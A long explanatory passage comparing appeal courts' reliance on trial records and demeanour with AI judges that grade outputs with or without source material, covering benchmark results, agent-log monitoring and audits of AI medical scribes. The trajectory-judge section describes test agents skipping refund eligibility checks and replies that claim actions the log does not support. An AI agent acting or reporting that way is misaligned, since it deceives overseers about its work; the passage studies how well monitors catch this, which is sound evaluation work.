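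Reconstruction can also fail altogether. In *United States v. Carrazana*, the transcript was missing the bench conferences from the first two days of a trial. Bench conferences are discussions between the lawyers and the judge that the jury does not hear, and they often contain the objections that an appeal depends on. The reporting company had apparently sent a box of tapes to the district court, which had no record of receiving it. The appeal court ordered a reconstruction under Rule 10(c), but it failed. By then the defendant had a new lawyer, who presumably had no memory of the conferences.

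The rule does not help people who can't pay. In the Ninth Circuit's *Thomas v. Computax Corporation* (1980), the appellant said that a transcript, the more accurate record, was "unavailable" because she could not afford it. The court concluded from earlier cases that the rule covers only transcripts that are physically unobtainable.

### The argument from demeanour

Even a perfect transcript leaves out how the witness looked and sounded, which lawyers call demeanour. In a 1919 decision that Leggatt quotes, Lord Shaw wrote that a witness's hesitation, or even "the turns of an eyelid", can give the person watching an impression that print cannot reproduce. He was surely right. In Blackwell's terms, a transcript is a noisier version of the testimony, so an ideal judge who heard the witness can do at least as well as one who reads the words, but this doesn't settle whether real judges do better.

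Tone can change what words mean. *Demeanor Credibility* (Timony, 2000) opens with a scene from the film *My Cousin Vinny*, in which a sheriff tells a suspect that he shot a store clerk and the suspect repeats the words in disbelief. In a written transcript, his reply would read as a confession. The joke about the new bride in the Bessemer City case is another example. An audio recording would solve both problems, but judges usually claim that demeanour also helps them recognise a lie.

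In a North Dakota drug case, police arrested Matthew Guthmiller, entered his house and seized a smoking device. An officer testified that he asked Guthmiller whether he wanted the people inside to leave and the doors locked, and that Guthmiller said yes. According to Guthmiller, he told the officer to get a search warrant and said the officer could tell everybody to come outside, but the officer would only have had to knock for that. The trial judge found that Guthmiller had consented to a limited entry. Chief Justice VandeWalle (2004), in *State v. Guthmiller*, upheld the finding because the trial judge had seen the witnesses, while the appeal court had only a "cold and lifeless record".

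But the trial judge's reasons, which VandeWalle quotes, do not mention how either man looked or sounded. The judge reasoned that officers could hardly clear a house and lock it without stepping inside, and anyone can follow that reasoning from the transcript. The judge must also have preferred the officer's version of the conversation, possibly because of the officer's demeanour, but the appeal court could not know whether that was the reason. Wellborn (1991), in *Demeanor*, argues that appeal courts should not uphold findings that are clearly wrong on the record just because demeanour may have influenced them.

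Timony, who was chief administrative law judge at the US Federal Trade Commission, reports a partial solution. A manual for administrative law judges recommends that they tie their impressions of a witness to specific behaviour. For instance, a judge might note that the witness talked comfortably until the questions reached the disputed issue, then became evasive and kept looking at the lawyer. Such a note restores some of the lost information to the record, but it is still the judge's own account, and the appeal court cannot check it without a video.

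### Can people recognise lies by watching?

At a conference on family law, Leggatt asked his audience of about 200 people whether a witness's demeanour may offer important information about honesty, and 85% said yes. He then described research that largely contradicts that view.

In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined 206 studies in which people had judged whether a speaker was lying. The average accuracy was 54%, where guessing would give 50%. People recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. Supposed experts, such as police officers, psychiatrists and judges, did no better than anyone else. There did not seem to be a talented few either. In a follow-up analysis, the best and worst participants in a study were on average 44.38 percentage points apart in accuracy, and luck alone would have put them 44.18 points apart.

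An invented example shows how little a 54% success rate helps. Suppose that 20 of 100 witnesses lie. A judge who relied on demeanour and had the average success rates would disbelieve about 9 of the liars and 31 of the 80 honest witnesses. Liars would make up 23% of the witnesses this judge disbelieved, compared with 20% of all witnesses. The judge would be right about 58 of the 100 witnesses. Someone who believed everybody would be right about 80 but would catch no lies.

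A clue that raises the probability of a lie from 20% to 23% deserves a little weight, so Leggatt goes slightly too far when he concludes that it is irrational to give demeanour any. But people give it far more. In Bond and DePaulo's analysis, seeming honest had more than twice as much effect on whether people believed a speaker as telling the truth did. The psychologist Tim Levine tested this by choosing recorded interviews in which the speakers' demeanour either matched or contradicted their honesty. Observers were typically right 70% to 80% of the time when it matched and 30% to 40% when it did not. The liars who seemed honest fooled the most experienced US government agents in the experiments 85% of the time.

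People look for the wrong signs of lying. An analysis of 158 possible cues found almost no connection between lying and eye contact, yet in a survey covering 75 countries, almost two-thirds of respondents said that liars won't look you in the eye. Welty, in *Human Lie Detectors*, mentions research suggesting that people fidget less when they lie, perhaps because keeping the story straight takes so much effort.

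Courts have made serious decisions on the assumption that seeing a witness's face helps people judge whether she is telling the truth. In 2013 a London judge ruled that a Muslim defendant could not give evidence while wearing a niqab, a veil that covers the face except for the eyes, because the jury needed to see her face. A later study in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands found that observers were no worse at detecting lies when the speaker wore a niqab. Critics have questioned its methods, but Bond and DePaulo also found that people who could only hear a speaker did about as well as people who could also see the speaker. People who could only see the speaker were right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

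### Watching compared with reading

An appeal judge normally reads the testimony, so experiments that compare watching a witness with reading a transcript are more relevant here than those that compare watching with listening. Wellborn describes several experiments of the first kind.

In 1968 Norman Maier and James Thurber staged interviews about whether a student had altered an exam before handing it back for a new grade. One group watched the interviews, another heard them on tape, and a third read transcripts. The listeners and the readers were both right about 77% of the time, and the watchers only 58%. However, the "students" were acting, and people acting out a lie for an experiment may behave differently from people who want to deceive someone.

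Later experiments used real lies and mostly found no difference in accuracy between watching a speaker and reading a transcript. Gerald Miller and Norman Fontes (1978) found that people who watched live, watched a video or read a transcript were about equally accurate, and no group did significantly better than chance. In a larger study from 1979, John Hocking and colleagues told criminal justice students that their ability to lie would be reported to their school. For statements about facts, observers who saw and heard everything were right 63.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who had only a transcript and 46.7% for those who had the picture without the words.

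Nearly all these experiments used short statements from strangers, with no other evidence and no cross-examination. One exception is a much older experiment from 1924, in which William Marston presented a case with 12 witnesses to four juries. Two juries heard the testimony live and two read it. The juries that read it reached more accurate and complete findings. Both juries that heard it believed a dishonest witness who told absurd stories with great confidence. Four juries are too few to prove much, but this experiment probably comes closest to comparing a trial court with an appeal court.

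Timony defends the use of demeanour against this research. He points out that the results conflict, and that people in the Hocking study did best when they had all the available information. However, their advantage over the transcript was only 1.2 percentage points and was not statistically significant. He also objects that a classroom lacks the oath and ceremony of a courtroom, which is a reasonable objection to the exact numbers. But Wellborn argues that trials also have features that could make demeanour harder to read. Lawyers coach their witnesses on how to appear, and hostile questions make honest people nervous. Psychologists call mistaking this nervousness for lying the Othello error, after Othello, who takes his wife's distress at his accusation as proof that she has been unfaithful.

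Timony's best evidence is a review by the psychologist Jeremy Blumenthal, who found more signs of deception in the voice than in the face, and reported that people were better at telling truth from lies when researchers told them to concentrate on tone. If this is also true in court, it is a reason to give appeal judges an audio recording, but it gives little support to the idea that they need to see the witness.

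Sometimes a judge observes a claimant, but not at the time that matters to the claim. Timony discusses American disability hearings in which the judge rejected a claim of severe pain because the claimant did not seem to be suffering in the hearing room. Other courts have called this "sit and squirm" jurisprudence. One of them explained that the issue was how much pain the claimant had when trying to work, and that how someone looks at rest is little evidence of that. The judge had seen the claimant at the hearing but, like the appeal court, had not seen the claimant at work.

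### Witnesses who are honestly wrong

Lying is only one reason testimony can be false. A witness may sincerely remember something that did not happen, in which case there is no lie to detect.

Wellborn describes a 1979 experiment in which Gary Wells and colleagues staged a theft in front of 127 people, one at a time, and asked each to pick the thief from a set of photographs. Mock jurors then watched the researchers question 24 witnesses who had chosen correctly and 18 who had chosen an innocent person. The jurors believed the mistaken witnesses as often as the accurate ones. They relied on how confident the witness seemed, which has little to do with accuracy.

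Lawyers objected that psychology students had asked the questions from a script, so in a study published in 1989, researchers moved to a real courtroom and let practising criminal lawyers and senior law students question the witnesses as they saw fit. Among jurors who saw an accurate witness, 68% voted to convict, compared with 70% of those who saw a witness who had identified an innocent person. Experienced lawyers did not improve the jurors' judgements, although the jurors could tell that they were better lawyers.

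These jurors saw and heard the witnesses testify, including under cross-examination, so an appeal judge with only a transcript seems unlikely to do better. Evidence from outside the testimony, such as a fingerprint or an alibi, could separate the accurate witnesses from the mistaken ones, but an appeal court working from a closed record can use it only if someone presented it at the trial.

### Reasons to defer without demeanour

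If reading a transcript is about as good as being in the courtroom for judging honesty, appeal judges could in principle decide the facts again themselves. Wellborn still thinks this would be a bad idea, and the reasons he and others give do not depend on witnesses' demeanor.

The trial judge knows the whole case and may have spent weeks on it, while appeal judges mostly read the passages that the lawyers point out. In *Fage v Chobani* (2014), an English dispute over who could sell "Greek yoghurt", Lord Justice Lewison wrote that a trial judge considers the whole sea of evidence, whereas an appeal court is only "island hopping". Appeal judges have this disadvantage because their time is limited. They could read everything, as the court of appeals did in the Bessemer City case, but they would have far fewer hours for other cases.

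Cost is the next reason. The opinion in *Anderson v City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* argues that trial judges become experts at finding facts because it is their main job, and that repeating their work on appeal would probably add very little accuracy at a huge cost. A simple model makes this plausible. Suppose that the trial judge is right about a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, that the appeal court is right with probability *q*, and that they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the probability that the appeal court is right is

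*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

If *p* and *q* are equal, this is always one half. If both are 80%, the two courts would disagree in 32 of 100 cases. The appeal court would correct 16 errors and introduce 16 new ones, so the appeals would add expense without improving accuracy.

Three judges usually hear an appeal, which strengthens the case for letting them decide the facts again. If each of them, like the trial judge, is right 80% of the time and all four err independently, the appeal majority will be right about 90% of the time, and in about 68% of its disagreements with the trial judge. But the appeal judges read the same transcript, hear the same arguments and talk to each other, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The clear-error rule is a compromise that leaves the trial judge's findings in place in close cases and lets the appeal judges step in where they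 are most confident. This helps if they are more likely to be right when they are more confident.

The last reason is finality. Losing parties would appeal more often if they could hope for a fresh decision on the facts, and everyone would have less reason to take the trial seriously. Many federal appeal courts used to decide facts afresh when the evidence consisted of documents, because they could see everything the trial judge had seen. A 1985 amendment to Rule 52(a) ended this practice by explicitly extending the clear-error rule to findings based on documents. Wellborn quotes a standard work by the legal scholars Wright and Miller, which holds that an appeal court should not disregard the trial court's findings even when it is equally able to decide, because doing so would damage confidence in trial courts and lead to more appeals.

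When an appeal court upholds a finding for the sake of finality, the parties get an answer sooner, but the finding is no more likely to be true. A later reader should not count the two courts' agreement as two independent opinions on the facts.

### Convictions that DNA later disproved

Normally nobody knows which of the findings that appeal courts uphold are false, but DNA testing has shown this for some criminal cases. In *Judging Innocence* (2008), the law professor Brandon Garrett examined the cases of the first 200 people in the United States exonerated by DNA tests after conviction. Most had been imprisoned for rape or murder. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about four in five of the convictions, and others involved faulty forensic evidence, informants or false confessions.

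Garrett found written decisions on appeal or other court review for 133 of the 200 people exonerated by DNA. Courts had reversed 14% of these convictions before the DNA results. To see whether judges had detected innocence, Garrett built a comparison group of people with similar convictions, from the same states and years, whom DNA had not exonerated. Without death penalty cases, which courts reverse more often, the reversal rate was 9% for the exonerated and 10% for the comparison group, so innocent people were no more likely to win than others convicted of similar crimes.

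In many cases the courts found an error at the trial but upheld the conviction because they considered the error harmless given the defendant's guilt. The judges had read a record that supported the verdict, and they used the strength of that record to excuse the mistakes in it.

The law mostly did not require appeal judges to try to identify innocent people, so we should not conclude that they tried and failed. Under the Supreme Court's 1979 decision in *Jackson v. Virginia*, a court reviewing whether there was enough evidence must view it in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether any rational jury could have convicted. One confident eyewitness is usually enough to meet that test, even if the appeal judges have doubts. Many of the exonerated also never challenged the evidence that had convicted them, or did not claim in court that they were innocent. Their lawyers may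 have known that such claims rarely succeed and concentrated on legal errors instead. English criminal appeal judges have more discretion in principle, since they can quash any conviction they consider unsafe.

Garrett's sample also leaves out many of the successes of record review, if there were any, because an innocent person who won an appeal and went free would usually have had no need for a DNA test years later. This lowers the reversal rate of the innocent. The comparison group does not leave out such cases, though it may contain innocent people whose cases left no DNA to test. With roughly 120 cases in each group, the study also could not have detected a difference of a few percentage points.

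So the study is good evidence that the American appeal system did not find these errors, but weaker evidence about what a careful reader could have found in the same files if allowed to look for them. To test that, researchers could give experienced judges the trial records of exonerated and other prisoners, without saying who was exonerated, and ask which convictions they doubt. The eyewitness experiments suggest that the judges would struggle to spot witnesses' honest mistakes, but they might do better with other errors, such as a confession that gets the details of the crime wrong.

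### When the appeal judges can watch the same video

Police now record many interrogations and wear body cameras, and software drafts police reports from some of those recordings. If the trial judge based a finding on a video alone, the appeal judges can watch the same video, so the argument that the trial judge was better placed to assess demeanour no longer applies.

In *State v. S.S.* (2017), the New Jersey Supreme Court had to decide whether appeal courts should still defer to a trial judge's findings when they can watch the same recording. Detectives had questioned a man on video, and the dispute was about whether he had invoked his right to remain silent. The trial judge watched the recording and found that he had, but the appeal judges watched it and disagreed. The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge, and ruled that appeal courts must defer to findings based on a video as long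 as sufficient credible evidence supports them. It cited the trial judge's experience in finding facts and the harm from retrying them on appeal, reasons that the research on lie detection doesn't undermine. It also observed that judges can watch the same recording and reasonably disagree. In the model above, sharing the video makes *p* and *q* roughly equal, so a second decision adds little.

Ten years earlier, the US Supreme Court had treated a video differently. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), Victor Harris sued a Georgia police officer who had ended a high-speed chase by ramming his car, leaving him paralysed. The lower courts provisionally accepted Harris's version of the chase, as courts normally do when deciding whether a case should go to a jury. The Supreme Court watched the recording from the police cars and concluded that it plainly contradicted him, and that no reasonable jury could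 believe his claim that he had posed little danger to others. Eight justices agreed that the case should end there, but Justice Stevens, who had watched the same recording, thought a jury should decide.

Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman showed the video to a diverse sample of 1,350 Americans for *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009). A clear majority saw it roughly as the Court had. But Black viewers, people with lower incomes, and people with liberal or egalitarian views were more likely to think that Harris had been less dangerous, or that the police had been wrong to use deadly force. The participants had all seen the same recording, but it could not settle their disagreements about how much risk the driving had created and whether the chase had been worth it.

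Kahan and his colleagues objected to the Court's claim that no reasonable person could see the tape differently, which had kept the case from a jury. They did not argue that the Court, or the majority of viewers, had misread the tape. They advised judges who are about to dismiss a case because of a video to consider first who might disagree with them, and whether those people would share an outlook or experience that the judges lack.

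## How much does an AI judge miss without the source?

Researchers can isolate the effect of missing information on an AI judge by changing only the information it is given. Kumar and colleagues did so on seven public datasets, keeping the model, the scoring and the rest of the prompt the same. Court cases can't isolate this effect because appeal judges and trial judges differ in workload and legal duties as well as in what they saw.

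The blind judge usually received the text under review and a list of error types to look for. The informed judge received the same input plus the source, meaning the material the text was supposed to follow, such as a news article, retrieved passages or the user's instructions. The main judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read each item three times.

Only the informed judge flagged the answer about the cost of a second floor. That answer comes from one of these datasets, RAGTruth, in which human annotators marked the errors in AI assistants' answers. Someone who knows building costs would have done little better than the blind judge, because the error is about what the retrieved passages contained rather than what a second floor costs.

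### Two ways to score a judge

A judge that flags everything finds every error, so the share of errors found (recall) isn't enough to score it. Balanced accuracy also counts the sound items that the judge leaves alone:

balanced accuracy = (share of faulty items flagged + share of sound items left alone) / 2

On a set of news summaries, the blind judge flagged 93% of the sentences with errors but also 80% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the 93% it rightly flagged and the 20% it rightly left alone, was about 0.565. Flagging every sentence would score 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

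F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the judge's complaints that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. For instance, a judge that flags 70% of the faulty text has an F1 of only about 0.2 if just 12% of what it flags is faulty.

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a dataset of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565–0.587 without the document and 0.775–0.795 with it. Some gap was inevitable, because judges without the document had to guess whether it supported a claim, and even a true claim can be unsupported. But the gap could have been smaller, and it could have narrowed with more capable judges.

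### Why better judges did not close the gap

On RAGTruth, the same three judges had these F1 scores:

| Judge | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Claude Opus 4.8 without the source scored well below Gemini 2.5 Flash with the source, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token. As with the 100 identical chest examinations, even a more capable judge cannot distinguish cases that look the same. Capability still helped, at least on this dataset, where the strongest judge gained the most from seeing the source.

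Three judges cover a narrow range, and Kumar and colleagues call the similar blind scores a plateau, not a proven limit. Under a looser scoring method, the blind Opus found 79% of the marked errors and the other two blind judges found 61% each, while the informed Gemini found 92%.

Checking an answer for internal contradictions did not make up for the missing source. Adding this check to the judge that couldn't see the source cut false alarms by about two-thirds, but it also cut the share of errors found from 65% to 30%. Most of the wrong answers were internally consistent but contradicted their source.

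A judge's general knowledge can partly replace the source when it includes the public fact that an account gets wrong. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges answered the question themselves, then used their answer as a reference. This made them much better at spotting wrong answers when their own was right, but worse at judging when it was wrong. This method is unlikely to help with a private fact, such as what a patient said on the phone.

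A judge's own beliefs can also cause errors. On factual questions from the HaluEval dataset, Kumar and colleagues found that a blind judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. They suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer and reject others, although the two prompts also differed in wording. Even a judge given a reference answer may ignore it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) deliberately supplied reference answers that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training, and found that the judges often failed to grade by them.

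The source was most useful for errors whose evidence lay outside the text. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 kinds of error by where their evidence lay. Seeing the source raised recall by 21 percentage points on average when the evidence was entirely outside the text under review, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely inside. In two sets of translations out of English, the judge did 7 to 11 points worse with the source, perhaps because it drew attention away from the language of the translation.

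### Missed errors and false alarms

The share of errors a blind judge misses is harder to measure because it depends on what counts as finding one. In a sample of 400 RAGTruth answers with 562 marked errors, the judge wrote complaints in its own words, and a small language model matched them to the marked errors. By this count, the blind judge found 65% of the errors and the informed judge 91%. Under a stricter rule, which counted an error as found only if a complaint quoted text that overlapped with it, the figures were 95% and 92%. The blind judge quoted so much of each answer that its quotations overlapped with nearly every error, even when the complaint was about something else.

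No human checked the matching, but a second AI model agreed with more than nine in ten of the decisions it rechecked on this dataset, which is some reassurance. The LLM-AggreFact results deserve more weight because they use that dataset's own labels and need no matching.

A judge that can't see the source can also flag too many correct sentences as errors. On the news summaries, giving the judge the article slightly reduced the share of errors it found, from 93% to 84%, but cut the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged from 80% to 31%. Judges that give overall ratings seem to be too lenient instead. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges without a reference gave generous ratings even to rejected responses, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that such judges give wrong answers too much credit.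 The instructions may determine whether a judge without the source is harsh or lenient, but either way it lacks the facts it needs to tell good answers from bad ones.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the study by Kumar and colleagues. They work for a company, Hosho, and may have a commercial interest in how people design AI judges. Results went in the expected direction for 50 of their 81 predictions, but only 32 met the bar they had set in advance. They recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot yet confirm the dates. Many of the failures concerned finer points of their theory, and the main predictions about these three judges on LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth held. But on HaluEval's dialogues and long documents, access to the source raised balanced accuracy by less than 0.03.

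### How much of the source is enough

A judge may not need the whole source. Kumar and colleagues had a judge check 166 RAGTruth answers using only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source. Its recall was 0.908, compared with 0.927 when it had the full source.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the judge kept 94% of its recall when it received everything except the selected sentences. The difference is clearer in the number of false alarms per error-free answer, which was 3.36 with the full source, 3.73 with only the selected sentences, and nearly three times the full-source number with the rest of the source. Someone also has to search the whole source to select the sentences, and that search starts from the claims in the answer, so finding omissions would require a different starting point.

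Irrelevant material did little harm as long as the judge also had the right source. Recall fell from 0.923 to 0.873 when the researchers placed the source among ten other documents. The plausible but wrong document mentioned earlier, taken from another question, raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. In a separate test, numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88, with almost no loss of recall.

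The most surprising result was that adding a correct, human-written summary to the news article made the judge less precise. The article alone had raised precision from 0.544 to 0.739, but adding the summary lowered it to 0.579, erasing 82% of the gain. A short summary omits many true details, and the judge apparently treated details missing from it as errors, even though the article confirmed them. A hospital that gave an AI judge an exemplary note alongside the recording might have the same problem.

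A reference answer helped when a question had only one right answer. On HaluEval's factual questions, balanced accuracy was 0.645 without the source or the correct answer, 0.852 with the source, and 0.919 with the correct answer.

### Revising on a blind judge's feedback

A wrong verdict does more damage when someone acts on it. Kumar and colleagues sent the judge's complaints back to the small language models that had written the responses and asked them to revise. For instruction following, a program then checked constraints such as length and format. The researchers checked responses to factual questions and arithmetic problems against known answers. The table gives the percentage correct before and after one round of revision.

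| | Instructions | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Blind judge's feedback | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Informed judge's feedback | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| Told only to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Perfectly accurate feedback | 90 | 81 | 91 |

In the instruction-following test, the models that were only told to revise fixed 98 constraints and broke 56. With the blind judge's feedback they fixed 90 and broke 331. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the broken constraints, and the models broke the other 146 while changing something else. Over successive rounds, the pass rate in a subset of 300 responses fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

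Few developers would build a judge like this one, which saw none of the instructions. The researchers also tested a more realistic version in which the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, as if those were in separate instructions from the developer. The pass rate still fell by 8 percentage points and ended about 14 points below the rate from simply asking for a revision.

The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On factual questions, the blind judge saw the question but not the source, as is common in practice. Its feedback lowered accuracy by about four points, but asking for a revision without feedback lowered it by three. On arithmetic, where the blind judge had not seen the problem, asking for a revision without feedback was by far the worst option, and the model made 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. So blind feedback was clearly worse than no feedback only in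 the instruction-following test.

The choice of judge mattered here too. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge instead of Gemini, blind feedback again lowered all three scores, but informed feedback raised all three, including a 16-point gain on the factual questions. These experiments changed only the responses, whereas training on such verdicts would change the model.

### Complete logs and incomplete records

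An independent experiment, *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), makes the same comparison with a cleaner design. An AI agent at a simulated customer-support desk must check that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. If it skips the check but refunds the right amount, its reply to the customer is the same as if it had followed the rules. Mohammadi copied correct runs and introduced one fault into each copy, producing 200 faulty runs with unchanged final replies.

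A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. When it saw every step but had to judge only the reply, it did worse, though still much better than a judge without the steps.

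Even with full access to the log, the judge missed some invented statements. In other runs, Mohammadi added a statement to the reply that nothing in the log supported, for example that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The judge that checked every step caught one of the four invented statements every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. It often discussed the reply without checking it against the log. All of these results come from one artificial environment and a fairly small model, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

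An incomplete record can make a judge worse. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges noticed when an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, and sometimes a line from a register of replacements. With a correct register, they caught nearly all the outdated citations, but a simple lookup would have caught as many.

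The researchers then deleted 24 replacements from the register, so that it listed the old standards as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations from the texts alone, but it caught only one with the faulty register. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. Unlike Blackwell's ideal decision maker, these judges did worse with the extra evidence, apparently because they relied on the register rather than the texts. Even changing the register's wording to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. A warning that the register was incomplete restored most of the catches for every judge except Gemma, but also brought back false alarms.

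### Human reviewers with and without sources

Sources also help people, though less than one might hope. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of AI answers from 1 to 5. One group saw only the questions and answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third group ran its own searches. Most of the search results contained a correct answer.

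| Average rating | No search results | Supplied results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Answers with minor errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Answers with major errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search result made people more sceptical of false answers, but only results from their own searches made them more confident in true ones. Answers with minor errors still scored above the midpoint of the scale.

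Many reviewers do not open a source when they have one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. When the system gave no explanation, adding links to sources reduced agreement with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. But 189 of the participants never clicked on a link. When the system was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so opening the source may not explain the whole difference.

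Reading the source may change a reviewer's judgement very little. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), annotators scored summaries from 12 AI systems, once without the article and once by how well each summary covered the article's important points. The systems' average scores under the two methods had a correlation of 0.926 (1 is perfect), and both methods favoured longer summaries. In a follow-up with four annotators, a person's score without the article predicted their own score with it better than other people's scores with the article did.

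## Who catches errors in AI-written medical notes and police reports?

The clinician who signs a scribe's note can check it against memory, and everyone who reads the note later depends on that check.

### From the visit to the signed note

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI scribe made by the company Suki works. The scribe retrieves details about the patient and the appointment from the hospital's record system, transcribes the conversation, and then uses a language model to summarise the transcript as a note in the usual format of the clinician's specialty. Once the clinician has signed the note, its readers include colleagues who treat the patient, auditors who check the quality of care and insurers who decide whether to pay for it. These readers usually don't have the recording of the conversation.

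Regulators rely on the signature too. In Great Britain, software that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, and Fox and colleagues point out that this classification depends on the review. The review protects patients only if clinicians read the notes and can recognise the errors. *From authoring to editing*, an article about trainee doctors who use scribes, argues that the published evidence has not established either condition.

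### Counting errors in 565 notes

The August 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues gives an idea of the errors clinicians have to catch. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. They used 57 recordings of British clinicians talking to actors, 45 simulated American visits and 40 scripts of their own. One scribe wrote two notes for each consultation, and the scribes produced 565 notes in total.

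A language model then searched every note twelve times, eleven times for one particular kind of error each and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Two models from different companies compared each of these with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if there was any defensible reason to. A third model settled their disagreements. This left 618 candidates, spread across 177 notes (31.3%). Several searches often found the same mistake, so the 618 candidates represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

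The set-up probably inflated some of these numbers. None of the scribes had the patient's record, which in a hospital would often supply the name and sex. Without invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The audit also has no human-written notes of the same consultations, so we can't tell whether the scribes did worse than doctors, whose own notes often fail to match the visit.

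The researchers then tested how much the result depended on their instructions. They had one of the models rejudge the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes, and this time told it to uphold any error, however minor, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

| Reviewer | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| First model, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
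| Second model, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tiebreaker, strict instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| First model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Every reviewer had the whole transcript, so missing information cannot explain these differences. The reviewers applied different standards for what counts as an error, much as the physicians in the chart-review studies disagreed about what counts as preventable. "One note in three" is therefore the rate under a narrow definition of error, and almost every note contained something that a reviewer using a broader definition would correct.

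Clinicians may be closer to the lenient standard. A physician on the research team and an independent clinician judged mixed samples of upheld and rejected candidate errors, without knowing which were which. Between them they accepted 32 of 33 upheld candidates and all 13 rejected ones, which came from a group the models had considered important. The samples are too one-sided to show whether nearly all of these candidates were real errors or clinicians tend to agree when someone points to a possible error.

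The strict instruction also affected some kinds of error more than others. The models upheld 32.2% of candidate errors involving wrong doses or measurements and 24.6% of those involving invented content, but only 6.1% of omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but a model under the strict instruction can often reject an omission on the grounds that the missing detail didn't matter. This may be why omissions made up only 23.1% of the errors in this audit, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers.

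Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have an interest in showing that such evaluation is needed. They did not use its products in the audit, and they published their prompts and all 618 findings.

### AI judges that have the transcript and still miss omissions

A hospital could have an AI judge check each note against the transcript. In their companion study, Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges can find omissions. They corrected a set of notes against lists of facts from the transcripts, then made copies with a single error each. In the main test set, 293 copies lacked a fact from the corrected note and 202 contained an added or altered statement.

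An AI judge scored the corrected note and the flawed copy separately. It earned a point if it gave the flawed copy the lower score and half a point for a tie, so guessing would average 0.5. Eight versions of the judge averaged 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

Even the higher omission scores overstate how useful these judges would be in a hospital, which has no corrected copy to compare with the note. When judging single notes, the best of the eight versions flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. Two other versions flagged more than 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the complete ones.

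These were informed judges in the previous section's sense, so giving a judge the source is not always enough. Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an omission leaves no text to point at, so the judge has to read the whole transcript and decide what the note should contain.

Rewording the instructions, combining eight answers from the same judge and having a program rewrite the prompt did little to help the judge tell incomplete notes from complete ones. These changes mostly affected how often it reported a problem. More room for reasoning helped one judge, raising its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but its score on false statements also rose, so the gap between the two kinds of error did not close.

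### Checking one fact at a time

What helped more was to start from the transcript instead of the note. Fox and colleagues built a procedure with four steps:

1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It finds about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes facts that are unsupported, repeated or out of place in a note, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
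3. The AI judge looks for each fact in the note and decides whether it is there.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The procedure turns each omission into a specific question, such as whether the note records the patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. It flagged 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes.

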